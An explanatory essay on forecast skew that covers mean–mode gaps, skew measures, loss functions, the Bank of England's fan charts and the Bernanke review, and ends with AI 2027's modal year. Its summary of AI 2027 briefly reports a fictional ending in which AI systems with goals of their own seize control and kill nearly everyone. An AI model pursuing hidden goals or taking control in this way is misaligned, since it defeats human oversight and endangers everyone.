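# Scenario probabilities and most likely paths: measuring skew in AI forecasts

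## Mode, median, mean and how scenarios reveal skew

People who forecast how artificial intelligence (AI) will develop usually either describe the single course of events they think most likely, or describe several and give each a probability. Readers can use those probabilities to calculate an average. If the average differs from the most likely course, the forecast is skewed, and the sign of the difference shows which side has the larger risks. Central banks have published such figures for inflation since the 1990s, and the same calculation works for any AI forecast that includes enough probabilities.

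A planner may need a number other than the most likely one, because a plan also has consequences if an unlikely outcome occurs. A finance ministry might accept a forecast that moderate AI progress with steady economic growth is the most likely outcome. If it budgets only for that outcome, it ignores a boom that would raise tax revenue and a disappointment that would lower it, and these effects may not cancel out. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted largely by language models under human direction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise governments to prepare for a range of AI futures instead of optimising around a point estimate. They compare this to defence planning, in which a government prepares for a war over Taiwan even if it thinks the war improbable, and warn against anchoring plans on "comfortable, seemingly probable futures".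 A planner who follows this advice still has to calculate how much weight to give the less probable futures.

### A worked example

A scenario is a described course of events or class of outcomes, with or without a probability attached. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (Adrian, Giannone and colleagues, 2026), a history and critique of central banks' forecasting methods, uses the word for a forecast that has different assumptions from the main projection and sometimes a different model. It treats a scenario as a conditional forecast, which describes what happens if its assumptions hold. "If AI progress is rapid, the economy will grow by 10% a year" is a conditional forecast, and it could be very good even if rapid progress had almost no chance of happening. An unconditional forecast takes every scenario into account, so it also needs their probabilities.

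Suppose a forecaster considers three scenarios for AI and gives each a rate of economic growth. The numbers are invented.

| Scenario | Growth per year | Probability | Probability × growth | Probability × distance from 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI | 2% | 0.35 | 0.70 | −0.35 |
| Moderate AI | 3% | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0 |
| Rapid AI | 10% | 0.15 | 1.50 | +1.05 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 3.70 | +0.70 |

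The mode is the most likely value of an uncertain quantity, here 3%. A modal path is a forecast that follows what its author thinks is most likely over time. Some forecasters call it a central path.

The median is the value that the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. With only three possible values, no number splits the probability exactly in half, so the usual convention is to add up the probabilities from the lowest value and stop at the first value where the total reaches 0.5. The slow scenario brings the total to 0.35 and the moderate one brings it to 0.85, so the median is also 3%.

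The mean, or expected value, is the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Here it is 3.7%, which summarizes the whole set of outcomes. No scenario in the table has growth of 3.7%, and the forecaster does not expect to see it.

The mean–mode gap (the mean minus the mode) is +0.7 percentage points. The last column of the table shows how much each scenario contributes. Rapid AI lies seven points above the mode and has a probability of 0.15, so it adds 1.05 points. Slow AI lies one point below the mode and has a probability of 0.35, so it subtracts 0.35. The forecast's upward skew therefore comes entirely from a scenario the forecaster considers unlikely.

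### From scenarios to one distribution

Real scenarios are less exact than these. Growth under rapid AI might be anywhere from 6% to 14%, and each scenario then has a probability distribution of its own. Multiplying each scenario's distribution by the scenario's probability and adding up the results gives a mixture:

f(y) = 0.35 × f_slow(y) + 0.50 × f_moderate(y) + 0.15 × f_rapid(y)

Here f(y) is the unconditional probability density of growth rate y, and each term on the right contains a conditional density. Adrian and colleagues use the same formula, but they count its weights as probabilities only if the scenarios are mutually exclusive, cover every possible outcome and come from the same model. A forecaster who lists "an AI investment boom" beside "rapid AI progress" counts some futures twice. If a forecaster leaves out a war or a ban on large training runs, the probabilities add up to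 one only because the forecaster ignored those futures. A linear pool applies the same sum to group forecasts by averaging the members' probabilities for each outcome, which produces a mixture. Quantile averaging, which averages the members' values at each percentile, generally produces a different distribution.

The mean of a mixture is always the weighted average of the scenarios' means, so in the example it stays at 3.7% however much spread the forecaster allows around 2%, 3% and 10%. The mode is much less stable because it depends on that spread. Suppose growth under slow AI follows a bell curve around 2% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and growth under moderate AI follows one around 3% with a standard deviation of one point. The mixture's highest peak is then close to 2%, and is about four times as high as the curve at 3%, because the slow scenario's 0.35 of probability is concentrated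 in a narrow band. The most likely value no longer comes from moderate AI, even though that is still the most likely scenario.

Dividing the outcomes differently has a similar effect. If the forecaster splits moderate AI into two variants, with growth of 2.8% and 3.2% and a probability of 0.25 each, slow AI becomes the most likely scenario at 0.35. The mean is still 3.7%, but the mean–mode gap grows from 0.7 to 1.7 points, although the forecaster hasn't changed their mind. Von Hippel (2005), a survey of cases where the textbook rules about skew fail, shows that when a distribution has several peaks, a tall, thin spike can put the mode almost anywhere while hardly moving the mean and median. Mixtures of distinct scenarios tend to have several peaks, so a mean–mode gap for AI is only as meaningful as the forecaster's reasons for dividing the scenarios as they did.

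### Three measures of skew

The mean–mode gap is the oldest of the measures in common use.

Mean–mode gap = mean − mode

In 1895 the statistician Karl Pearson proposed dividing the difference by the standard deviation, which removes the units. According to *Finite population inference for skewness measures* (Pasquazzi, 2024), Pearson wrote the difference the other way round, as mode minus mean. In the modern order, mean minus mode, the example scores 0.26, since the standard deviation is about 2.7 points. The undivided gap is easier to read, and the Bank of England uses it to summarise its judgement of risk.

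A different idea is to ignore distances and count probability on each side.

Balance of probability = P(outcome above the mode) − P(outcome below the mode)

Arnold and Groeneveld introduced a closely related measure in 1995. Tajuddin (1999), in *A comparison between two simple measures of skewness*, says it is based on the cumulative probability at the mode and ranges from −1 for extreme left skew to 1 for extreme right skew. In the worked example, the balance of probability is 0.15 − 0.35 = −0.20.

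The two measures have opposite signs. By the mean–mode gap, the risks to 3% growth lie on the upside, yet growth is more than twice as likely to come in below 3% as above it. Both statements are correct, but people often talk about "upside risk" without distinguishing them. *Accounting for Uncertainty and Risks in Monetary Policy* (Bauer, Berge and colleagues, 2025), a background paper for the US Federal Reserve's strategy review, defines the balance of risks as the direction in which outcomes are more likely. A footnote links this balance to skewness, with positive skew indicating upside risk. For the three scenarios, the definition gives downside risk, but the footnote gives upside risk if the reader measures skewness by the mean–mode gap. The paper treats uncertainty separately, as the spread of outcomes, so a forecast can be very uncertain and still perfectly balanced.

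Central banks also define risks "tilted to the upside" differently, as Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld (2011) show in a table in *How informative are central bank assessments of macroeconomic risks?* For the Bank of Canada, and for Sweden's Riksbank until 2006, the phrase meant that the mean was above the mode. For most of the others, including the central banks of Hungary and Portugal, it meant that an outcome above the mode was more likely than one below it. The difference rarely matters for the banks. Several of them drew their forecasts with a two-piece normal curve, which joins two halves of different width at the mode, so the wider half has both the longer tail and the larger share of the probability. Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld note that the definitions imply each other for many asymmetric distributions. In a list of scenarios, one definition can hold without the other, because the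 author can give a small probability to an outcome very far from the mode.

Von Hippel gives a real case with a similar shape. The 2002 General Social Survey asked Americans how many adults lived in their household, and 38% of answers were below the median, 49% were at it and 13% were above. The long tail is on the right, and the standard coefficient of skewness (the average cubed distance from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation) is positive. Yet the mean is below both the median and the mode, because the shorter left side holds so many more households. Von Hippel finds such conflicts common when a quantity takes only a few values. They are rarer and usually milder in smooth, single-peaked curves. *Extensions of true skewness for unimodal distributions* (2022) cites an example, the Weibull distributions with a shape parameter between 3.44 and 3.60, where the coefficient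 is positive but the mean, median and mode are in the order that textbooks associate with negative skew.

The remaining measure avoids the mode altogether. It uses the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, written Q10, Q50 and Q90.

Quantile skewness = (Q90 + Q10 − 2 × Q50) / (Q90 − Q10)

The numerator is the distance from the median up to Q90, minus the distance from the median down to Q10. Dividing by the distance from Q10 to Q90 keeps the result between −1 and 1. Pasquazzi traces the idea to Arthur Bowley's *Elements of Statistics* (1901), which used quartiles, and the version for any pair of percentiles to a 1975 paper by David Hinkley. In the example, Q10 is 2%, the median is 3% and Q90 is 10%, because the accumulated probability passes 0.90 only when the rapid scenario is included. Quantile skewness is (10 + 2 − 6) / (10 − 2) = +0.75, a strong upward skew.

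Percentiles have the practical advantage that they exist even when extreme values make the standard deviation infinite. *Non-Existent Moments of Earnings Growth* (2022), a study of changes in people's incomes, found that the data rejected a finite standard deviation for some groups of earners, so any measure that divides by it is meaningless for those groups. The paper also notes a drawback of percentiles, which is that they take no account of observations at the very end of the tail.

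### How much depends on the tail

If the forecaster moves 0.10 of probability from rapid AI to moderate AI, moderate AI is still the most likely scenario and slow AI still has a probability of 0.35. The forecaster has only become more sceptical about rapid AI.

| | Rapid AI at 0.15 | Rapid AI at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Mean–mode gap | +0.7 points | 0 |
| Balance of probability | −0.20 | −0.30 |
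| Quantile skewness | +0.75 | −1 |

The mean–mode gap is now zero, although the distribution is still lopsided, because a 35% chance of losing one point of growth offsets a 5% chance of gaining seven. This is the main weakness of the gap as a measure of skew. A gap of zero can mean that the distribution is symmetric, or that a more likely small deviation on one side cancels a less likely large one on the other.

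Quantile skewness has swung from strongly positive to −1, the lowest value it can take. This happens because once rapid AI has a probability of 0.10 or less, the 90th percentile is no longer in the rapid scenario and drops from 10% to 3%. The measure does not change as the probability falls from 0.15 to just above 0.10, and then it drops in one step. Below that threshold, it also does not depend on how high growth is in the rapid scenario. With rapid AI at 0.05, raising growth in that scenario from 10% to 30% lifts the mean by one percentage point but leaves quantile skewness at −1.

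The balance of probability has moved least, and in the expected direction. But it would be the same whether rapid AI meant growth of 3.1% or 300%, so it doesn't measure the stakes. The standard coefficient of skewness rises from 1.8 to 3.6 because the boom is now a greater outlier relative to the rest of the distribution, and cubing the distances from the mean magnifies its effect.

As long as moderate AI remains the mode, the mean–mode gap equals seven times the probability of rapid AI, minus the probability of slow AI. Moving one percentage point of probability from moderate to rapid AI adds 0.07 points of growth to the gap, while moving it from moderate to slow AI subtracts 0.01. A forecaster who cannot tell a 5% chance of rapid AI from a 15% chance therefore cannot say whether this forecast has any upward skew by this measure. The result depends heavily on the probability of rapid AI,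 which is the hardest to judge because such an outcome has few or no precedents.

The size of the outcome matters just as much, and often the forecaster never states it. If the top scenario is a class of outcomes, such as "growth above 5%", someone has to choose a typical value for it before computing a mean. Choosing 10% gives a mean of 3.7%, while choosing 20% gives 5.2% and triples the gap. Vansteenberghe (2024), in *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts*, faced this problem with the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, where respondents spread probability over fixed intervals of inflation and the top interval has no upper end. Vansteenberghe closed it at 10.62%, the highest inflation the euro area had recorded in the period, and cautions that when respondents put much probability in the top interval, the measured spread partly reflects that choice. Inflation at least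 has a historical maximum to use, but past records give little idea of where to set an upper limit for growth driven by AI more capable than any yet built.

Vansteenberghe also concludes that skewness computed from a handful of intervals is too noisy to show the direction of risk by itself. Respondents to the European survey use nearly six intervals on average, while a forecast with three AI scenarios has about half as many.

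### Which number to report

Whether a planner should use the mean, the median or the mode depends on how serious different errors are. Statisticians express this with a loss function, which assigns a penalty to each combination of forecast and outcome. The best single number is the one with the lowest expected penalty. The penalties for the original three scenarios are as follows.

| Forecast | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Chance of missing |
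|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10.10 | 1.70 | 0.65 |
| 3% | 7.70 | 1.40 | 0.50 |
| 3.7% | 7.21 | 1.89 | 1.00 |

If the damage from an error grows with its square, so that doubling the error quadruples the damage, the mean is the best forecast. Large errors then account for most of the total damage, and reducing them requires moving the forecast some way towards the boom.

If the penalty is proportional to the error, the median is the best forecast. Raising a forecast slightly brings it closer to every outcome above it and further from every outcome below it, so this reduces the expected penalty only while more than half the probability lies above the forecast.

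The mode is the best forecast only if every miss is equally bad, however small. A forecast of a continuous quantity has zero probability of being exactly right, so the rule must count any forecast within some tolerance as a hit. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that the best forecast is then the midpoint of the interval most likely to contain the outcome, and that this midpoint approaches the mode as the interval shrinks.

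Few planners face an all-or-nothing loss function. Wallis (1999), in *Asymmetric density forecasts of inflation and the Bank of England's fan chart*, called the use of one to justify a published mode unrealistic, and Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld were surprised that nearly every central bank in their survey published the mode anyway. There is still a good reason to publish the mode, though it hardly justifies budgeting with it. A modal path is a coherent story of causes and effects that people can examine and dispute, whereas a mean of 3.7% doesn't correspond to any such story.

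Overestimating and underestimating growth can also have different costs. Suppose a grid operator must build capacity in advance, and each percentage point of growth it underestimates costs k times as much as each point it overestimates. Its best forecast is the k/(k + 1) quantile of its distribution. While k is below about 5.7, that quantile falls in the moderate scenario, or in the slow one if k is small enough. Above 5.7, the best forecast jumps to 10%, and the operator should build for a boom that it gives a 15% chance, even though its beliefs about AI haven't changed.

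Confusing the mean, median and mode can make a good forecaster look bad. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. An expert who knew the true process always gave the correct mean, while a pessimist always gave 0.05. The expert had a much lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61. But the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because the distribution had a long upper tail and its median was less than half its mean. Gneiting recommends telling forecasters beforehand either how they will be scored or which summary to report. Otherwise readers cannot be sure what a number means. He quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who say that people asked for their "best prediction" may give a mean, a median or a mode, and that some may lean towards whichever error they fear less. A published date for the arrival of an AI capability is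 ambiguous in the same way unless its author says which summary it is.

All of this takes the forecaster's probabilities as given. A forecaster is calibrated if, for any value p, the events they give a probability near p happen about a fraction p of the time. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022) takes this informal definition from the statistician A. P. Dawid. Checking the 15% for rapid AI would take many forecasts of similar events with known outcomes, and the record of such forecasts for AI is still short.

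## The Bank of England's fan charts: a most likely path with a judged skew

From 1996 the Bank of England published its inflation forecasts as fan charts, in which coloured bands spread out around a most likely path and show how probable other outcomes are. The Bank has since dropped them, but they are still a useful example for measuring skew in AI forecasts, because the Bank wrote down how it turned a discussion of risks into a number and issued enough forecasts for economists to compare with what happened.

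The Bank's earlier chart had a single line inside a shaded area, which extended above and below the line by the average size of forecast errors over the previous ten years. Three of the Bank's economists, Britton, Fisher and Whitley, complain in *The Inflation Report projections* (1998) that readers concentrated on the line and mistook the edges of the shading for upper and lower limits. The chart also left out much of the Bank's own thinking. In internal meetings, the Bank typically spent at least as much time on how the central projection might be wrong as on refining it.

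A fan chart combines three judgements by the Monetary Policy Committee (MPC), which sets UK interest rates and took over the forecast in 1997. The committee starts with the most likely path for inflation, which is the mode at each date. It then judges how uncertain that path is, starting from past forecast errors and widening or narrowing the fan if it expects the future to be less or more predictable. According to the Bank of England's *Assessing the MPC's fan charts* (2005), the committee temporarily widened the fan in February 2003 because of the threat of war in Iraq. Finally, it judges whether the risks are balanced. If it thinks inflation is more likely to exceed the central path than to fall short of it, it makes the bands above the path wider than those below. In the original design, the darkest band had a 10% chance of containing inflation at any given date, and all the bands together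 had a 90% chance.

### How a risk became a number

Britton and colleagues illustrate the skew with an event from 1997, when several building societies (mortgage lenders owned by their members) became banks and their members received windfall payments. The Bank thought people would most likely spend only a small part of the money in the first year, and built its central projection on that assumption. But it thought they were much more likely to spend above that amount than below it, so the windfalls were an upside risk to consumer spending.

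To quantify such a risk, the staff chose a plausible alternative assumption, such as faster spending of the windfalls, and used an economic model to estimate how much it would change the inflation forecast. The MPC gave the alternative a probability. The staff multiplied the change in inflation by that probability, did the same for every other unbalanced risk, and added up the results.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that faster spending has a probability of 0.25 and would raise inflation in two years' time by 0.8 percentage points, while a stronger pound has a probability of 0.10 and would lower it by 0.5 points. Weighted by probability, the first risk adds 0.20 points and the second subtracts 0.05, for a total of +0.15. The Bank treated such a total as the gap between the mean and the mode, because a probability-weighted average of alternative forecasts estimates the mean. The last column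 of the worked example in the previous section was calculated the same way.

In practice, the calculation could run from the risks to the skew or the other way. Britton and colleagues explain that committee members could choose a probability either from the underlying analysis or by looking at its effect on the inflation forecast. If the finished chart didn't match the members' view, the staff would change the alternative assumptions, the probabilities or the model's responses until it did. Outsiders who saw only the chart therefore could not tell whether its skew was the sum of separately judged risks or an overall impression for which the committee had found suitable components.

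### The two-piece normal distribution

The gap is one number, and a fan chart needs a whole distribution. The Bank used the two-piece normal curve from the previous section, which Wallis (2004), in *An Assessment of Bank of England and National Institute Inflation Forecast Uncertainties*, gives in full. With mode μ, spread σ1 below the mode and spread σ2 above it, the density is

f(x) = A × exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ1²) for x ≤ μ

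f(x) = A × exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ2²) for x ≥ μ

A = √(2/π) / (σ1 + σ2)

The constant A makes the total probability equal to one. Both halves have the same height at the mode, so the area under each is proportional to its spread. This gives the probability on each side:

P(outcome below the mode) = σ1 / (σ1 + σ2)

The mean and variance are

mean = μ + √(2/π) × (σ2 − σ1)

variance = (1 − 2/π) × (σ2 − σ1)² + σ1σ2

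If the two spreads are equal, the mean equals the mode and the curve is an ordinary normal distribution. If σ2 is larger, the mean is above the median, which is above the mode. The Bank wrote the same curve with a single spread σ and a skewness parameter γ between −1 and 1, where σ1² = σ²/(1 + γ) and σ2² = σ²/(1 − γ). Its staff chose the mode, the uncertainty and the gap between the mean and the mode, then adjusted the curve to match them.

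The balance of probability for this curve is (σ2 − σ1)/(σ1 + σ2), which always has the same sign as the mean–mode gap. A committee that reports a positive gap therefore implies that inflation is more likely to be above the mode than below it, whether or not the committee discussed this.

A two-piece normal can badly misrepresent a list of scenarios. One with the same mode, mean and standard deviation as the three AI scenarios in the previous section gives growth a 58% chance of exceeding 3%, compared with 15% in the scenarios. The curve can reproduce the gap between their mean and mode only by moving probability from below the mode to just above it. Britton and colleagues recognised that one shape might not suit every forecast, and suggested a two-humped curve for a case where two quite distinct scenarios were almost equally likely.

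### February 2011 and August 2024

In February 2011 the Bank's forecast for inflation two years ahead had a mode of 1.62% and a mean of 2.02%. The gap of 0.40 points gives the difference between the two spreads:

σ2 − σ1 = 0.40 / √(2/π) = 0.40 / 0.798 ≈ 0.50

The upper spread, σ2, was therefore half a point larger than the lower spread, σ1. This difference alone does not determine the probability on each side of the mode, because it skews a wide fan less than a narrow one. If σ1 was 1 point and σ2 was 1.5, inflation had a 40% chance of falling below the mode of 1.62%. If they were 2 and 2.5, it had a 44% chance.

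The MPC's target was 2%, so the mode was well below it and the mean was almost exactly on it, which affected what the forecast implied about interest rates. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, explains that the forecast assumed rates would follow the path expected by financial markets. If it then showed inflation above 2% in the second or third year, investors could infer that the committee thought this path was too low. A mode of 1.62% therefore suggested that the path was too high, while a mean of 2.02% suggested that it was about right. The probability of exceeding the target doesn't determine which reading is right either. With spreads of 1 and 1.5 points, the median is about 1.94% and inflation has a 48% chance of being above 2%.

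The Bank was still publishing both the mean and the mode in August 2024, when the mean for inflation was 0.3 points above the mode. That corresponds to a difference of about 0.38 points between the spreads on either side of the mode.

### Why the Bank led with the mode

The Bank put the mode at the centre because it came from one consistent set of assumptions about the economy. Britton and colleagues argue that this gave the committee something to compare events with as they unfolded. If people spent their windfalls faster than the central projection assumed, the committee could see which assumption had failed and what else depended on it.

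Wallis objected in 1999 to the all-or-nothing loss function that using the mode as the central forecast implies. He also pointed out that the definition of monetary stability referred to average inflation over a number of years. If the risks are usually on the upside, a series of modes will understate that average even if the committee judges every one of them correctly, while a series of means would not.

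The objection also applied to the bands. The Bank drew each one with the same probability density at its upper and lower edges, which leaves unequal amounts of probability above and below the fan when the forecast is skewed. The November 1997 forecast of inflation a year later is an extreme example. Its mode was 2.19%, its mean was 2.72% and its standard deviation was 0.75 points. The formulas above then give spreads of about 0.38 and 1.05, and a 73% chance that inflation would exceed the mode. Of the 10% of probability outside the coloured bands, about 7 points lay above them and 3 below, though a reader might well have assumed an even split. Wallis proposed a fan made of central intervals, which leave the same probability on each side, and argued that it would show more clearly how far the risks lay above the inflation target.

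The Bank partly accepted the case for the mean. Its 2005 evaluation of its forecasts compares outcomes with the mean rather than the mode, on the grounds that only the mean weights every outcome by its probability. The evaluation gives the example of a bet that pays £10 if a coin lands on heads and loses £10 if it lands on tails, where the coin lands on heads two thirds of the time. The most likely result of one toss is a £10 profit, but the average profit over many tosses is £3.33 per toss. (The article says £6.67, which leaves out the losses.) The committee nevertheless kept using the mode in its commentary and press releases.

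### Were the bands the right width?

If the probabilities in a fan chart are correct, half of all outcomes should fall in the central 50% band over a long run of forecasts. The Bank of England counted how many outcomes fell in that band for forecasts published from February 1998 onwards. Inflation is measured by RPIX, the retail price index without mortgage interest payments, the measure the MPC targeted until the end of 2003.

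| Forecast | Outcomes | In the central 50% band |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation, one year ahead | 24 | 15 (63%) |
| Inflation, two years ahead | 22 | 18 (82%) |
| Growth, one year ahead | 25 | 13 (52%) |
| Growth, two years ahead | 21 | 15 (71%) |

Most of the bands were too wide, especially two years ahead. Formal tests of the whole distribution gave similar results for inflation. They found no significant evidence against the charts up to five quarters ahead and some evidence against them at longer horizons. The growth charts failed the tests at short horizons, mainly because statisticians later revised the growth figures.

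Wallis reached much the same conclusion in 2004 from 22 forecasts of inflation one year ahead, published between August 1997 and November 2002. About 11 of the outcomes should have fallen within the middle half of their forecast distributions, but 15 did. He blamed the Bank of England's use of forecast errors from the less stable years before it adopted its current approach to monetary policy. The Bank was more cautious about narrowing the fans. It knew inflation had become steadier but couldn't confidently explain why, and it argued that a risk that hadn't materialised might still have belonged in the forecast.

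The inflation charts do better over a much longer sample. In *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025) compared the fan charts with quantile regression, a statistical method that estimates each percentile of future inflation or growth from current data such as oil prices and financial conditions. Their sample runs from 2004 to early 2025, so it includes the financial crisis, the pandemic and the inflation of 2022. Across all horizons together, the inflation charts passed three versions of a calibration test, and the growth charts passed one of the three.

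For inflation, the fan charts generally gave more probability to what happened than the regressions did. In the upper tail, where an upward skew matters most, the fan charts' advantage shrank at longer horizons and was gone by three years ahead. For growth, the regressions did better in the tails at most horizons of a year or more.

### Did the skew point the right way?

These tests assess the mode, width and skew together, so a chart with a poor skew can pass if the rest is good. Wallis's table of forecasts and outcomes makes it possible to check the skew alone. Of the table's 22 forecasts, 13 were skewed upward, four were skewed downward and five were symmetric. For eight of the 17 skewed forecasts, inflation ended up on the side of the mode that the committee had favoured, and for the other nine it ended up on the opposite side.

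That is weak evidence against the committee, although it looks no better than tossing a coin. Most of the skews were small, so even if every one had been exactly right, the formulas for the two-piece normal imply that inflation would have landed on the favoured side only about ten times out of 17. Chance could easily account for the difference between ten and eight. The forecasts also overlap, so one surprise affects several in a row. Seven of the nine failures were upward skews in forecasts made between August 1998 and November 2000, when the pound stayed strong for longer than the Bank expected and held inflation down.

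Inflation exceeded the mode by 0.08 points on average and the mean by only 0.01, so the average skew was about right. But the skew in a particular forecast was a weak guide to how far inflation would later exceed the mode. The correlation between that excess and the mean–mode gap was only about 0.15, and the root mean square error was 0.41 points for the mean and 0.42 for the mode. Two of the largest surprises followed the forecasts of May and August 2002, which had no skew because the committee judged the risks to be balanced. A year later, inflation was above the mode by 0.85 and 0.56 points respectively. Wallis attributes the underestimates of this period largely to surprisingly high house price inflation.

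A skew can also be in the right direction but too small. In their OECD working paper *Calibrating GDP fan charts using probit models*, Turner and Chalaux (2019) find that even when the Bank's MPC correctly foresaw the nature of the risks, it was too timid in translating them into a skew. They suggest the committee may have found it embarrassing to further widen one side of fans that already looked wide.

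So we can't tell from the record whether the committee could judge skew. Those 17 cases took more than five years of quarterly forecasts to produce. Someone who publishes one skewed AI forecast a year would need 17 years to collect as many, and the outcomes would take longer to arrive because most AI forecasts look more than a year ahead.

### The case for dropping the charts

In 2023, after inflation had risen far above the Bank's forecasts, the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. He interviewed staff and committee members and watched them prepare the November 2023 forecast. His April 2024 report recommends eliminating the fan charts, which he says have "weak conceptual foundations".

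Bernanke accepts past forecast errors as a reasonable first estimate of uncertainty, though they do not account for later changes in the economy or in forecasting methods. But from what he saw and heard, the committee's changes to the width and skew had little or no explicit basis in data or quantitative analysis, and so gave a false sense of precision. The committee also carried its judgements over from one forecast to the next, so a skew could persist without anyone arguing for it again.

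Bernanke adds that the charts for inflation, growth and unemployment should be consistent with each other. Strong consumer demand tends to raise both growth and inflation, while a jump in oil prices raises inflation and lowers growth, so a new risk to one variable should usually change the skew of the others. The committee did not make these adjustments systematically. Doing so would take hundreds of simulations with different combinations of shocks, which he considers impractical.

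The procedure in 1998 was very different. The staff simulated each unbalanced risk, the committee gave it a probability, and the same models produced the skews for inflation and growth. The Bank's economists had promised "an explicit account of every discussion and decision" behind the chart. David Aikman, one of the economists who responded to the review, writes that by 2024 the Bank did not use its macroeconomic model at all to generate the charts, and instead based them on past errors and the committee's judgement. Much of Bernanke's criticism is therefore about a skew that was no longer connected to particular scenarios, and applies less to the idea of calculating a skew.

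Bernanke also thought that the charts failed as communication. The media rarely showed them, and most of the journalists and investors he interviewed saw little value in them. He wanted to replace them with a regular section on uncertainty that would include the record of past errors, a verbal description of the main risks, and alternative scenarios where useful. He recommended dropping the published means too, because their calculation depends on the width and skew of the fans. Without the means, readers could not calculate the mean–mode gap, and they could not measure skew from the scenarios either, because he did not ask the Bank to publish numerical probabilities for them.

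### The replies

The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all of Bernanke's recommendations and agreed that fan charts had not been an effective way to tell the public about risks. It was less sure that scenarios alone could do this, and said the question needed careful consideration.

Outside economists were divided. Aikman and Barwell collected 28 short responses in *The Bernanke Review* (2024). Kate Barker thought the charts in their existing form had probably outlived their time, but that scenarios would be less good at conveying uncertainty about how a known shock would work through the economy. Charles Goodhart, a former MPC member, argued that the number of possible scenarios is huge and that choosing among them is "even more ad hoc than the fan chart". Michael Grady called it a retrograde step to stop quantifying the balance of risks.

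Aikman saw an accountability problem with scenarios. The Bank could check over a long period whether inflation had fallen in each band of the fan chart as often as the chart implied, but he could not see how anyone would check scenarios in this way. His point holds for scenarios without probabilities. If a bank describes an oil shock and the shock never comes, nobody can say whether the bank was wrong to worry about it. Probabilities would make a long series of scenarios testable, although the evidence would build up slowly, as it did with the 17 skewed forecasts.

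Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, argues that scenarios and distributions are most useful together when the risks are lopsided. A scenario shows what a particular risk would do, and a distribution shows how probable the outcomes are. She also warns that a bank may leave out scenarios that matter for policy, but that adding more makes its message harder to follow. She doesn't defend the old method of drawing the fans, and points to statistical models that can now estimate a whole distribution with less judgement.

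Alan Taylor, a committee member since 2024, gave the most direct defence of the charts in June 2026, two months after the Bank had published a set of scenarios with no central forecast. In *Central reservations*, Taylor (2026) praises the fan chart for showing both uncertainty and the asymmetry of risks. He concedes that the Bank sometimes got both the central forecast and the skew wrong, that it mixed statistics based on past errors with ad hoc judgement, and that it had no separate tool for discussing extreme events. He attributes these faults to how the Bank made the charts, and thinks better methods could reduce them.

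His main argument is that "even if one takes out the fan chart, the fan is still there", because committee members still have views about which outcomes are likely and which side the risks are on. A scenario is also a departure from some central case, so the staff need that case even if they don't publish it. If it is wrong, the scenarios built around it will be wrong too.

Building scenarios may require a central case, but that case does not supply their probabilities. Taylor acknowledges that scenarios alone cannot provide a baseline probability distribution, and suggests that the Bank could publish them with guidance on how likely each outcome is. He also cites the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), which found that much of the largest error in 2022 came from energy prices and other global factors that departed from the Bank's assumptions after Russia invaded Ukraine.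 This limits what any skew around a central forecast could have achieved that year. Markets had not foreseen those energy prices either.

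## AI 2027: a most likely year read as a central forecast

AI 2027, one of the most widely read AI forecasts, has a single year in its title and leaves most of its probabilities to footnotes and supplements, so many readers took 2027 for the authors' central estimate. The Bank of England, by contrast, drew a fan around its most likely path and also published a mean.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems become good enough at programming to speed up its research. In early 2027 the systems come close to doing all of its coding, and China steals a copy of them. They then help build better systems, and within about a year OpenBrain has a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain races on despite signs that its AIs have goals of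 their own, and by 2030 those AIs control almost everything and kill nearly everyone. In the other, it slows down for a few months, switches to a safer design and keeps control, though with little margin for error.

"AI 2027" describes its scenario as a best guess and gives predictive accuracy as its goal, but adds that the scenario depicts "one of many possible futures". The scenario is therefore a modal path, at least in intention.

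### How 2027 went from median to mode

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, wrote an earlier scenario in 2021 that ran to 2026. OpenAI hired him a year later, and after leaving in mid-2024 he founded the AI Futures Project to produce the sequel, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He and the forecaster Eli Lifland had started a first draft in January 2024, when Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2027. The group defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and also calls it top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI.

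In February 2025, two months before publication, Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028. He said his main reason was an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who estimated how long AI would take to master an existing set of tests and how much longer it would take to close the gaps between those tests and real work. The scenario kept its original date. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 podcast interview, Lifland explains that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, so the team made few changes of that kind.

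Kokotajlo still thought 2027 was the most likely year, so a date that had started as his median ended up as his mode. An arrival date can't be earlier than today but can be very far off, so its distribution usually has a long right tail and a median later than its mode. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the scenario saying that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians were "somewhat longer". The phrase "somewhat longer" links to a page about right-skewed histograms.

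The medians come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), which lists what Kokotajlo and Lifland believed at each date.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (first draft) | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
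| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland began work on a story set 11 years before his median, and at publication the gap was still four years. He says in the interview that nearly everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to the modal year.

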